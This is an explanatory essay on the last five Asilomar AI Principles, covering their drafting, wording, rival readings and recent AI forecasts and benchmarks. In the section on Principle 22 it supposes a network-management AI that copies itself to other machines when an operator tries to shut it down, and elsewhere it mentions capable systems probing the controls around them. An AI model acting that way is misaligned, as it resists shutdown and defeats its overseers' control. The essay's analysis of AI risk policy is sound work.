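# The Asilomar AI Principles on capability limits, catastrophic risk, self-improving AI and superintelligence

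## The text of the five principles and where it came from

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 statements on how people should research, build and use artificial intelligence (AI). The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, released them in January 2017 after a conference at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. Five of the principles deal with research and thirteen with ethics and values. The last five, numbers 19 to 23, appear under the heading "Longer-term Issues" and concern AI far more capable than any that existed then. They cover how far its abilities might go, its importance, what to do about the gravest risks, how to treat systems that improve or copy themselves, and whom superintelligence should serve.

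The principles are not law, and signing them is voluntary. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), the organisers hoped only that the list would supply "aspirational goals" and material for discussion. *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge institute whose founders spoke at the conference, reported over 1,500 signatures by the end of that January. The count on the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has since reached 5,720. In 2023 California's legislature adopted a resolution supporting the principles, which AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) lists as enacted. The resolution as introduced, available from the legislative database LegiScan, reproduces all 23 principles.

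### The conference and the 90% rule

FLI was founded in 2014. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024), a critical history of the principles, names Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre among FLI's founders. The conference was by invitation and ran from 5 to 8 January 2017, according to the programme in FLI's *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017). It brought AI researchers from universities and companies together with economists, lawyers and philosophers. IIIM (2017), an Icelandic research institute whose director attended, put the number of participants at 150. That roughly matches the number of names under FLI's group photograph, while Blue and Hogan's figure of over 1,000 does not.

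The choice of Asilomar recalled a 1975 meeting there, where about 140 scientists, mostly molecular biologists, gathered to agree on how to do recombinant DNA research safely. They recommended that an experiment's containment match its estimated risk. Principles 20 and 21 apply the same idea of proportion to AI, and both use the word "commensurate".

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) describes the drafting process in *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). The organisers read reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, compiled a long list of views and condensed it into a set of principles. They surveyed the attendees before the meeting and revised the list heavily. At Asilomar, small groups reviewed the wording, added new principles and in several cases produced competing versions of the same principle. FLI then surveyed all the attendees on every version. Each of the final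 23 principles had the support of at least 90% of participants.

A 90% threshold favours general wording. With 150 people in the room, sixteen objectors can block a sentence, and every definite detail in it (a responsible party, a date, a penalty) gives somebody a reason to object that a vaguer sentence would not. Suppose each detail loses the support of a different 5% of participants. A sentence with two details keeps exactly 90% and passes. A third detail reduces its support to 85%, and it fails. The 5% is an invented figure, but the effect does not depend on it.

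*The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019) argues that large majorities can agree on phrases such as "the benefit of humanity" "exactly because they carry with them few if any real commitments". It contrasts these phrases with the pledge by some companies not to develop technology for autonomous weapons, which is specific enough to hold people to account and has many dissenters. Asilomar's Principle 18 supports this argument, because even someone who builds lethal autonomous weapons could sign a statement that an arms race in them "should be avoided".

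General wording also lets people agree for opposite reasons. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who signed the principles, told the Future of Life Institute that he agreed with Principle 19 because scientists should not make unjustified assumptions about anything. But it bothered him because he took it as a hint that superhuman AI was close, and he was more worried about job loss and terrorist misuse. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, who also signed, held that safety researchers should assume AI will become "maximally capable" and prepare for that. The 90% figure is therefore good evidence that the participants found the wording acceptable, but much weaker evidence that they would have acted alike. They were also a selected group. Blue and Hogan stress that the people who stood to build and sell the technology had a large part in setting the terms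 for everybody else.

Complaints about vagueness began at the conference itself. A blogger who attended called most of the draft principles "generic platitudes" in Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), but also reported that people at some tables argued over them fiercely. *It's time for some messy, democratic discussions about the future of AI* (2017), by Stilgoe and Maynard, welcomed the sentiments but found them "all rather Motherhood and Apple Pie"; Maynard had also attended. The philosopher Patrick Lin, another attendee, defended the list, telling Gizmodo that the group was trying to set standards in a field with "no cohesive identity". Whittlestone and colleagues likewise allow that broad principles can serve as a checklist and as a basis for later standards and regulation. The five principles differ a good deal in how much a later rule-maker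 could build on each.

### The five principles one by one

**Principle 19, Capability Caution.** Signatories agree to "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities" because there is no consensus about those limits. Nobody, in other words, should plan as though they knew that AI will stop short of some level. The debate centers on two levels, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI, in the broad sense common among researchers, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions differ over which tasks count and how well a system must do them. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in practically every field of thought. A program that beats every chess grandmaster is neither, because it does only one thing. Principle 19 covers only upper limits and contains no forecast of when, or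 whether, AI will reach either level.

**Principle 20, Importance.** The drafters held that advanced AI "could represent a profound change in the history of life", and that people should therefore plan for it and manage it with matching care and resources. By writing "could", they claimed that such a change was possible without saying how probable it was. Somebody who puts the chance at one in fifty and somebody who thinks it nearly certain can both sign, but they will disagree about how much care is warranted. The drafters also did not specify when AI becomes "advanced".

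**Principle 21 (Risks)** requires that the risks posed by AI systems receive "planning and mitigation efforts commensurate with their expected impact". Expected impact is the probability of each outcome multiplied by the size of its harm, summed over the possible outcomes. The principle covers every risk from AI but singles out catastrophic and existential risks. A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale from which humanity could still recover. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would be catastrophic if societies could rebuild. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might count as existential even if few people died in its making.

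**Principle 22, Recursive Self-Improvement,** requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" if the process could rapidly increase the quality or quantity of AI. In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves AI, and the improved AI makes the next improvement; the statistician I. J. Good described its runaway form in 1965 as an "intelligence explosion". In self-replication, an AI system makes working copies of itself on other computers.

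The principle's scope depends on how "designed to" is read. Read literally, the phrase limits the duty to what the builder intended. Suppose developers train a system to manage computer networks, and it copies itself to other machines when an operator tries to shut it down. The literal reading excludes this system because nobody designed it to copy itself, although this is surely the sort of thing the drafters were worried about. A looser reading, in which "designed" includes whatever the design foreseeably produces, would cover some such cases. The text defines neither "designed" nor "strict".

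**Principle 23, Common Good.** Under the last principle, people should develop superintelligence only "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals". They should also develop it "for the benefit of all humanity", and not just for a single state or organisation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had proposed a very similar rule in his 2014 book, which made the word "superintelligence" familiar. The word "only" makes the two conditions necessary for building superintelligence but creates no duty to build it. A person who thinks that nobody should ever develop superintelligence can therefore accept Principle 23, as can a person who wants it soon and for everyone. The principle also leaves open whether good intentions are enough, because "in the service of" and "for the benefit of" can describe either what the developers aim at or what actually results.

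### Must, should and nobody in particular

Principles 21 and 22 contain the word "must", while 19, 20 and 23 contain "should". The only other principle that contains "must" is Principle 13, on personal data and liberty. Writers of technical standards conventionally use "must" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation that people may set aside for good reason. By that convention, the drafters gave risk and self-improvement more weight than the other three subjects. It is hard to know whether they meant to, because FLI's account of the drafting does not explain the difference, and so many people worked on the text that some of the verb choices may be accidental.

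Although Principle 21 uses the word "must", it requires only effort in proportion to expected impact, so a developer who estimates that impact as tiny can comply with a tiny effort. Principle 22 has no such sliding scale, which makes it the most demanding of the five on paper, but it applies to the narrowest class of systems.

The five principles also leave unclear who should act. The "we" of Principle 19 could be the signatories, AI researchers or humanity at large, and Principles 20 to 23 do not specify who is to plan, mitigate, control or refrain. A company and a government could both sign Principle 22 and each regard the strict measures as the other's job. Some earlier principles are more definite. Principle 5, on avoiding a race, is addressed to "teams developing AI systems", and Principle 9 to "designers and builders". None of the last five sets a deadline, whether by date or by stage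 of AI progress. Nor do they give anyone the job of checking compliance, whereas Principle 8, on AI in the courts, calls for "a competent human authority" able to audit a system's explanations.

Still, the five principles form a rough argument. Principle 19 rules out dismissing very capable AI in advance. If such AI is possible, its effects could be enormous, so under Principles 20 and 21 the effort put into managing it should match the stakes. Principle 22 covers one dangerous route, in which the capabilities or number of systems might grow faster than people could respond. Principle 23 states the purpose for which anyone may build superintelligence. Much of this depends on the first step. If AI were certain to stall below the human level, nobody would need a rule about superintelligence, although Principle 21 would still cover the risks of ordinary systems.

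Blue and Hogan object that the whole list assumes AI will develop superintelligence. This overstates the text, since Principle 19 advises against strong assumptions, Principle 20 uses the word "could", and Principle 23 sets a condition on something that may never happen. Their objection is stronger as a criticism of the list's emphasis. Weld, who signed the principles, thought Principle 19 suggested much the same thing, and a principle about how to develop superintelligence draws attention to the subject even when it is worded conditionally.

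### AI in early 2017

In January 2017 the subject matter of these principles was largely speculative. The most famous AI system was AlphaGo, from the London company DeepMind, which had beaten the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in March 2016. Slate Star Codex reported that by the time of the conference it had become much stronger and was playing moves that human masters had long ago dismissed as stupid. AlphaGo had learned partly by playing against itself, but it improved only at Go. Speech recognition was another success. The Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017) mentions Deep Speech 2, a system that *MIT Technology Review* had named among ten breakthrough technologies of 2016. The public did not yet have large language models, the text-generating systems behind later chatbots. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind those models,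 in June 2017, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

Some attendees also held different jobs then. The same attendee list describes Sam Altman as president of Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, and co-founder of OpenAI. It lists Dario Amodei as a research scientist at OpenAI. Anthropic, the rival company he now leads, did not yet exist.

Judging by the programme, the questions were still quite open. One panel at the workshop before the main conference was titled "Will we ever build human-level AI?", and another, as Conn lists it, debated whether recursive self-improvement would mean "fast takeoff, slow takeoff or no takeoff". FLI expected a major change "over unknown timescales". Research on AI safety was only just becoming respectable. Slate Star Codex retells a story, from one of the talks, about a postdoctoral researcher who hid his interest in the subject from his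 professor and later learned that the professor had been secretly working on it too.

This is relevant to the 90% agreement because strict controls are easier to accept for a kind of system that nobody can yet build. In January 2017, probably no signatory had to change anything in the laboratory because of Principle 22 or 23.

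## Capability Caution: assumptions about the upper limits of AI

Principle 19 is based on a lack of consensus, and the people who signed it interpreted it quite differently. Around the time of the conference, Ariel Conn interviewed several attendees about it for FLI. Some gave advice about what to believe, others gave advice about how to plan, and one urged against holding AI back.

In this debate, an upper limit is a level of ability that AI cannot pass. The principle allows people to assume some limits, because there is a consensus about them. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine for every possible program whether that program will ever stop running. No chess player, human or machine, can force a win from a drawn position against a perfect defence. The disputed limits are far lower, near the level of human ability. People disagree, for example, about whether AI can do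 original science or run a company.

### Three readings of one sentence

Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, gave the most literal reading of the principle. In Conn's *Bart Selman Interview* (2017), he thought it incorrect to assume either that AI will reach superhuman ability or that some limit will stop it. Earlier periods of exciting progress in AI had come to a halt, so he would not promise that the gains of the previous two or three years would continue, but he would not assume that they would end either. The principle's wording supports him, since "there is no limit" is itself a strong assumption regarding upper limits.

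Read this way, the principle rules out certainty and leaves people free to follow the evidence. Someone can comply while giving AI a 10% or a 90% chance of ever surpassing human scientists. A research minister would violate the principle by refusing to fund any work on the question on the grounds that machines will never do science. The drafters did not specify how confident an assumption must be to count as "strong", and a one-in-a-million estimate is hard to tell from a flat denial if people act on both in the same way.

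FLI's own explanation of the principle went further. *How Smart Can AI Get?* (Conn, 2017) said that until there is concrete evidence of what AI can achieve, "it's safer to assume that there are no upper limits". Roman Yampolskiy similarly advised preparing for maximally capable AI. In Conn's *Roman Yampolskiy Interview* (2017), he based this advice on a comparison with cryptography and complexity theory. Cryptographers assume that an attacker knows everything about a cipher except the key and has a great deal of computing power. Complexity theorists commonly rate an algorithm by its running time on the hardest input. Yampolskiy wanted AI safety researchers to plan for the worst case in the same way. A person could follow this planning advice while expecting AI to stall.

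Guruduth Banavar, then a vice president at IBM Research, told Conn in *Guruduth Banavar Interview* (2017) that intelligence is the ability to process information from every source in order to predict the future and adapt to it, and that machines might well be able to do that. He also said he did not want "artificial limits on how advanced AI can be". Here "limits" means restrictions that people might impose, rather than facts about machines that people might be wrong about. Conn quotes his IBM colleague Francesca Rossi expressing a different hope, that there is no upper limit to what AI could add to human intelligence, as opposed to replacing it.

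Only Selman's reading follows from the lack of consensus, and it requires few further assumptions. If well-informed people disagree about how far AI can advance, the evidence is probably too weak for anybody to be certain. The disagreement has continued since the conference. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts every month through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), asked them in 2025 what share of American sales of newly approved drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs in 2040. The top quarter of experts put it at 50% and the bottom quarter at 10%. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts as groups, so the institute found no sign that profession explained the disagreement.

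Banavar's reading does not follow. An engineer who does not know how much weight a bridge can bear has no reason to omit a weight-limit sign, and may have good reason to put one up. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, has proposed a deliberate limit on AI, which would slow research to delay superintelligence until 2040 and give the world time to prepare. The proposal would make no sense if AI were bound to stall, so it is consistent with Principle 19. The Future of Life Institute has since gathered a coalition against "unsafe superintelligence", which suggests that it does not read its own principle as Banavar did.

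### What it costs to be wrong

Planning for AI without limits requires a further premise about how bad each kind of mistake would be. Conn's *Stefano Ermon Interview* (2017) shows how easily people assume this premise without noticing. Ermon, a computer scientist at Stanford, started from the lack of consensus and inferred that it is better not to assume what AI will be unable to do. A few sentences later he concluded that when prediction is this hard "it's better to play it safe", but he did not discuss the downsides of doing so.

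Suppose that preparation costs C, that very capable AI would do harm H if nobody had prepared, and that preparation would remove a fraction r of that harm. There are then four possible outcomes.

| | AI stops near the human level | AI goes far beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| People prepared | They spent C and did not need to | They spent C and suffer the remaining harm, (1 − r)H |
| People did not prepare | They lose nothing | They suffer the whole harm, H |

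Let p be the probability of the right-hand column. The expected loss is C + p(1 − r)H with preparation and pH without it, so preparation is worthwhile when C is less than p × r × H. Suppose the harm H is 1,000 units and precautions would remove a fifth of it (r = 0.2). If the precautions themselves involve a loss of 2 units, they are worthwhile when p exceeds 1%. If they involve a loss of 100 units, perhaps because they would mean giving up years of useful medical research, p has to exceed 50%. The lack of consensus shows only that p is not close to 0 or 1, which is enough to justify the 2-unit precautions but not to decide whether the 100-unit ones are worthwhile.

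Yampolskiy did state the premise that the top-left cell of the table is nearly harmless: "If we are wrong we will still be in great shape." This is surely right for a few hundred researchers working on safety. It is much less obvious for a long halt to AI development, which would sacrifice a great deal if AI would have stalled harmlessly anyway. His argument also needs r to be well above zero, and he had doubts about that himself. In the same interview he predicted that people would lose all control over superintelligent systems, and hoped at best to find out whether the control problem was solvable and to gain some time. If control is impossible, the precautions worth taking are those that delay or prevent such systems, and these are among the ones that require large sacrifices.

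The comparison with cryptography is also imperfect. A cryptographer plans for the worst case because an attacker will look for it, which makes it likely, but no attacker sets the future level of AI to defeat human plans. A planner who considers only the worst outcome also ignores p, and would adopt any precaution that costs less than r × H even if the chance of needing it were one in a billion. The analogy works better for the narrower problem of a capable system that is searching for weaknesses in the controls around it. Its designers then face something like an attacker, and should not rely on it to miss a weakness.

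### Dan Weld's objection

Dan Weld's complaint that the principle hints at the approach of superhuman AI was partly about other participants at the workshop. In the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview*, he recalled that a number of them believed in an immediate danger. He expected computers to overtake people at one specific task after another, with driving and radiology perhaps next, long before any system did so across the board. He was glad that some people were studying AGI, but he objected to the attention it took from problems likely to arrive sooner.

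Principle 19 deals only with how capable AI can become, which is a separate question from when it will get there. Someone who believes that AI has no relevant limit may also think that superhuman systems are three centuries away, and so have no near-term emergency to worry about. Someone who expects AI to match people within five years and then never improve again does have one, despite believing in a limit.

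The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* separates whether AGI will arrive from when, in its results from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The institute defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Assuming the panel does agree before 2100, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The 80% figure is only a loose guide to AI's limits, because AGI might arrive after 2100 or the panel might fail to agree about it. The wording of such forecasts also affects what they mean. The institute had earlier reported that experts saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, but corrected this after commenters on *Introducing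 LEAP* objected. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panellists would choose that description.

This answers Weld's objection to the wording but not his point about attention, which others have since repeated. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) accepted that highly capable AI could pose extreme risks, but argued that more urgent harms should come first when researchers have limited resources. In the table's terms, Weld and Brookings are arguing that C is larger than it looks, because money and expertise devoted to distant systems are not available for present ones. This is a reasonable argument about priorities, but it depends on how soon very capable AI will arrive, which Principle 19 does not settle.

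Weld also raised a stronger objection to the table. He argued that a system's immediate danger depends less on its intelligence than on its autonomy, meaning what it has the power to do and what constrains it. The automated trading system of Knight Capital, an American brokerage, lost $440 million in 45 minutes, while AlphaGo, which was far more intelligent, could not hurt anyone. The table is therefore too optimistic in showing no loss for unprepared people if AI stalls, since weak systems given powerful controls can do serious damage. This strengthens the case for constraining what automated systems may do, because such constraints are useful whether or not AI has a limit. Plans for controlling a superintelligence are useful only if one can exist.

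One Chinese translation of the principle would have suited Weld better than the original. A bilingual copy of the Future of Life Institute's principles, on the computer science website of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, translates "strong assumptions" as 过高假设, or "excessively high assumptions", and moves the lack of consensus to the end of the sentence. Translated back, it reads roughly, "We should avoid excessively high assumptions about the upper limit of future AI capabilities, but there is not yet a consensus on this." A reader would naturally take this as a warning against overestimating AI. The final clause also suggests that people disagree about the warning, whereas in English the lack of consensus is the reason for it. Students who read this version could have learned nearly the opposite of what FLI intended. The copy doesn't name a translator and FLI lists its own Chinese version,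 so it would be unfair to blame FLI for the wording.

### Claimed limits and what happened to them

Claims that AI will not soon be able to do something are easiest to check when they include a specific test and a date. Since June 2025, LEAP has collected many such claims from more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and about 1,400 members of the public. Although these are forecasts rather than flat denials, someone who expects AI to keep failing a test beyond 2030 is, for planning purposes, assuming a limit for the next several years.

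The most striking case is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2025 that only 23% of experts and 6% of the public in the first LEAP surveys predicted that AI would saturate the benchmark by the end of 2030, by which it meant that AI could solve, unaided, a typical problem that might take a doctoral student several days. The best score on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

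The launch score is based on the original 50 problems, while Astra's is based on a corrected set of 43 that Epoch published in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections may explain part of the rise, because the original answer key may have marked some right answers wrong, but they could hardly explain most of it.

A forecast about programming failed even faster, on thinner evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes a survey from November and December 2025 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute concluded that its median expert was "substantially underestimating"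 progress, and noted that in earlier work both domain experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY.

A reader commenting under that post gave a reason for caution. The section had only 15 problems, so each was worth nearly seven percentage points, and GPT-5.2 had solved five. When the institute asked its question, the four best models had each solved one, and between them they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 therefore added two to the number that AI systems as a group had solved. The forecasters were still wrong by a wide margin, but that margin amounts to a few problems.

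Forecasts of time horizons have done better so far. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on software tasks and estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. When LEAP opened a survey on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at 3.1 hours. That is still within the forecast, as the Forecasting Research Institute noted, but more than four-fifths of the rise expected by the end of the year had occurred in under three weeks. For tasks of eight hours, the median expert expected 80% success by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037.

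At a 50% success rate, the same model's horizon was at least 16 hours, compared with about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the newer figure is a lower bound. METR also revised its method in March 2026, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. Neither point changes the direction of the trend. The figures apply only to the kinds of task in the collection, mostly software tasks with results METR can check, and a 16-hour horizon does not mean a model can replace a person for two working days.

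The ARC-AGI tests come closest to a deliberate search for a limit, because the ARC Prize Foundation designs them around puzzles that are manageable for people but hard for AI systems. Language models without extra reasoning scored 0% on ARC-AGI-2 at its launch in March 2025, and Google reported 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro less than a year later. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small interactive environments whose rules the player has to discover. People can solve all of them, but the best AI model at launch scored 0.5%. By July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached about 30%.

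GPT-6 Astra's result in September shows how much a score can depend on the harness, the software that passes observations to a model and manages what it remembers. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% on another that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. The lower score is the appropriate one for comparison with other models, but the higher one is relevant to Principle 19 because an upper limit on AI would have to hold for models together with whatever software people build around them.

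Other predictions have overestimated AI. In December 2024, Elon Musk thought it "increasingly likely" that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute compared his remark with its experts' more modest forecasts. Three months after Musk's date, the best models made almost no progress in the environments of ARC-AGI-3. Selman's reading covers both Musk's mistake and the experts' mistakes. FLI's interpretation would have encouraged Musk's mistake if taken as a belief rather than as a rule for planning.

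### The case that present methods will hit a limit

Most serious arguments that AI has an upper limit concern particular methods. Helen Toner's *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI* (2025) treats how far the current approach can go as an open technical dispute. She notes that GPT-style models have kept improving, partly through training in step-by-step reasoning, but that they also make false statements, are unreliable, have limited memory and show diminishing returns from training. Three well-known sceptics have developed some of these objections.

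Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, regards large language models as "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, a view he repeated to the French magazine Alliancy in September 2026. He has long argued that text contains too little about how the physical world behaves, and that a system needs an internal model of the world in order to plan. He has also argued that errors accumulate as a model produces an answer. Suppose the answer takes n steps and the model has a probability e of going wrong at each. If the errors are independent and the model can never recover from one, the chance of a correct answer is (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1% per step, that chance is about 37% after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500.

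The formula is correct, but both of its assumptions are doubtful for newer systems. A model can recover from an error by running its own code, finding that a test fails and fixing the fault. The growth in METR's time horizons would be hard to explain if every error made the task fail, unless error rates had also fallen very steeply. This evidence bears less on LeCun's argument about the physical world, because models have improved fastest on tests made of text, code and simple grids. LeCun is not sceptical about AI in general. At Asilomar he gave a talk, which Weld enjoyed, on how to extend a neural network so that it could learn the full abilities of an agent. A reader can accept everything LeCun says about language models and still expect other designs to surpass the human level.

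The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that the dominant methods suit tasks where rough results are good enough, and that making the models larger would not make them trustworthy. The wall he predicted has not appeared in benchmark scores. His point about trustworthiness has held up better, and METR's figures illustrate it. The model with a time horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success had a horizon of only about three hours at 80%.

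The philosopher Toby Ord offers a simple model of this gap in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). If an AI system has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, its success rate halves each time the task lengthens by the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon should then be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth. For a 50% horizon of 16 hours, that gives roughly five hours at 80% and 14 minutes at 99%. The measured 80% horizon is even shorter than the model implies. Employers who need work to be right 99 times in 100 may therefore find the system much weaker than they would expect from its 50% horizon. The gap doesn't imply an upper limit on capability, however, because in Ord's model all the horizons lengthen together, so if the 50% horizon doubles, the 99% horizon does too.

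Ord also makes an argument based on cost. A 2020 study by OpenAI researchers found that a language model's prediction error falls as a power of the computing used to train it, with an exponent of about 0.05. Using ten times the computing lowers the error by about 11%, and halving the error takes roughly a million (2²⁰) times as much. Progress that depends on multiplying computing power must slow once companies can no longer afford the next multiple, and in a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum Ord expected "appreciable slowing" from 2027 onwards. This is probably the strongest of the sceptical arguments because it does not depend on naming a task that AI will never do. However, it predicts a slowdown only in the progress that comes from adding computing power. Small reductions in prediction error have accompanied large gains in useful ability, and better methods can get more from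 the same computing, although returns to research effort may diminish too.

People have announced slowdowns too early before. Brookings noted in July 2025 that some evidence showed improvements had slowed recently. That month, the best score on FrontierMath's Tier 4 was about 5%. One mistimed observation does not refute Ord's forecast, whose date has not yet arrived. The forecast is also consistent with Principle 19, since Ord gives reasons for it and it could turn out wrong. A government would go against the principle if it treated the forecast as certain and stopped preparing for the possibility that it is wrong.

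### Why a perfect score does not show that there is no limit

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. If every pupil in a class gets full marks on an arithmetic test, the teacher learns that they can all do that arithmetic, but not which of them could prove a theorem. Similarly, Astra's result on Tier 4 rules out any limit below the level of those 43 problems, but it doesn't show how much further the system could go. METR's 16-hour boundary doesn't show how much further systems could go either.

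Benchmarks also sample an unrepresentative part of human work. Their designers need tasks that are self-contained, fairly short and easy to mark. Developers can also train systems most easily on these tasks, because an automatic marker can supply the training signal. AI might therefore progress rapidly on them and still reach a limit in work whose results can't be judged for years, such as choosing a research programme or running a ministry. The history of the ARC-AGI tests is also compatible with such a limit, since each new version included tasks that the leading systems could not do, although they then caught up quickly.

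A single success is enough to refute the claim that AI cannot do a particular task, and such predictions have repeatedly failed. These failures are a good reason to distrust confident statements about where AI's limit lies, particularly those that place it just beyond what current systems can do. However, no number of successes can establish that AI has no limit at all, since the next task may always be one it cannot do.

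## Importance: AI as a change in the history of life

Principle 20 contains the boldest claim of the five. Conn's *Preparing for the Biggest Change in Human History* (2017), the Future of Life Institute's commentary on the principle, compares advanced AI with the use of fire, the invention of agriculture, the industrial revolution and possibly computers and the internet, and reports that many people expect it to "tower over" them. These are all events in human history. The principle refers to "the history of life", which began more than three billion years before humans existed, so an invention could transform every economy in the world and still be a small event on that scale.

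### What each comparison requires

The industrial revolution is the least demanding comparison for AI. Machines took over most physical work, so to match it, AI would have to take over most mental work and the gains would have to spread through the economy. AI would not need goals of its own to do this. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), even the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, prominent critics of talk about superintelligence, expect that AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks. The philosopher Dan Williams goes further in Mounk's *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won't Kill Us*, predicting a change at least as large as the industrial revolution in a much shorter time.

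An economic change can alter the history of life through its side effects. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo estimated in 2018 that livestock make up about 60% of the mass of all mammals and wild mammals only about 4%. Farmers caused this without creating a new kind of life or intending to change the course of evolution.

*The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), by the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, counts language among eight great changes in the history of life, along with others such as the origin of the genetic code. Several of these changes created a new way to store information and pass it on. Language allowed people to inherit what others had learned, as well as their genes. To belong on the same list, AI would have to let knowledge build up from one generation of systems to the next without passing through a human mind. This already happens in part. Copying a trained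 model transfers everything it has learned, which no parent can do for a child, and developers train some models on text that other models wrote. But people still decide what to train and what to keep, and most of the knowledge came from human writing. So far AI looks more like printing, a powerful extension of language, than like language itself.

In his book *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark defines life as a process that can maintain its complexity and replicate, and divides it into three stages according to how much of itself it can redesign. Evolution shapes both the body and the behaviour of Life 1.0, such as bacteria, which swim towards sugar without having learned to. Humans are Life 2.0, because evolution still determines most of the body but people learn languages, trades and beliefs during their lives. Tegmark estimates that a person's synapses store about 100 terabytes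 of information and their DNA about one gigabyte, so most of what an adult knows cannot have come from the genes. Life 3.0 would also redesign its own body. Tegmark half-seriously rates present-day humans at 2.1, because pacemakers and artificial knees are a small step in that direction.

To be Life 3.0, AI would have to replicate and redesign both its software and its hardware without engineers doing the work. As long as people run the chip factories and power stations, AI is better described as a tool that Life 2.0 uses to build better tools. Guruduth Banavar of IBM expected roughly this when he endorsed the principle. He told Conn that humans and AI working together would "transform life on the planet", and that autonomous AI was too far off.

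Tegmark's definition does not require consciousness. In an interview (Davey, *Transcript*, 2017), he pointed out that nobody chased by a heat-seeking missile cares whether it has feelings. But he thought consciousness would matter enormously if machines outlived humanity, because a universe of machines that experienced nothing would be as good as dead. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* assumes that future machine minds will be conscious persons and compares their arrival to sharing the Earth with Neanderthals. Principle 20 does not depend on this comparison, which requires the most of AI. There is no accepted test for whether a machine is a conscious person.

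### Objections from Walsh and Firth-Butterfield

Toby Walsh, a professor of AI, told Conn that "you could put any society-changing technology in place of advanced AI" in the principle. He mentioned the steam engine, the internet, social media and fire, and thought people had failed to plan properly for most of them.

Walsh's objection is half right. If "social media" replaces "AI" in the principle, it is still sensible to say that people should manage it with care and resources that match its importance, but it is much less plausible that it could be a profound change in the history of life on Earth. The objection therefore shows that the duty to plan is not special to AI, but it does not refute the claim about AI's importance. Walsh wanted to keep the duty, saying that once people realise AI will be groundbreaking, everything that should apply to a groundbreaking technology should apply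 to AI. Since most of his examples are failures, they support planning better than people did before.

Tegmark gave a reason to treat AI differently from most of Walsh's examples. In Davey's transcript of the interview, Tegmark said that people had managed earlier technologies by learning from their mistakes, inventing the fire extinguisher after fire and the seat belt after the car. He thought this would be a terrible strategy for nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and superhuman AI, because the first serious mistake might leave nobody able to learn from it. On this argument, the important difference is whether people can recover from an error, which doesn't set AI apart from nuclear weapons or synthetic biology. The argument also applies only to very powerful AI, since people can still learn from mistakes like a chatbot's bad advice.

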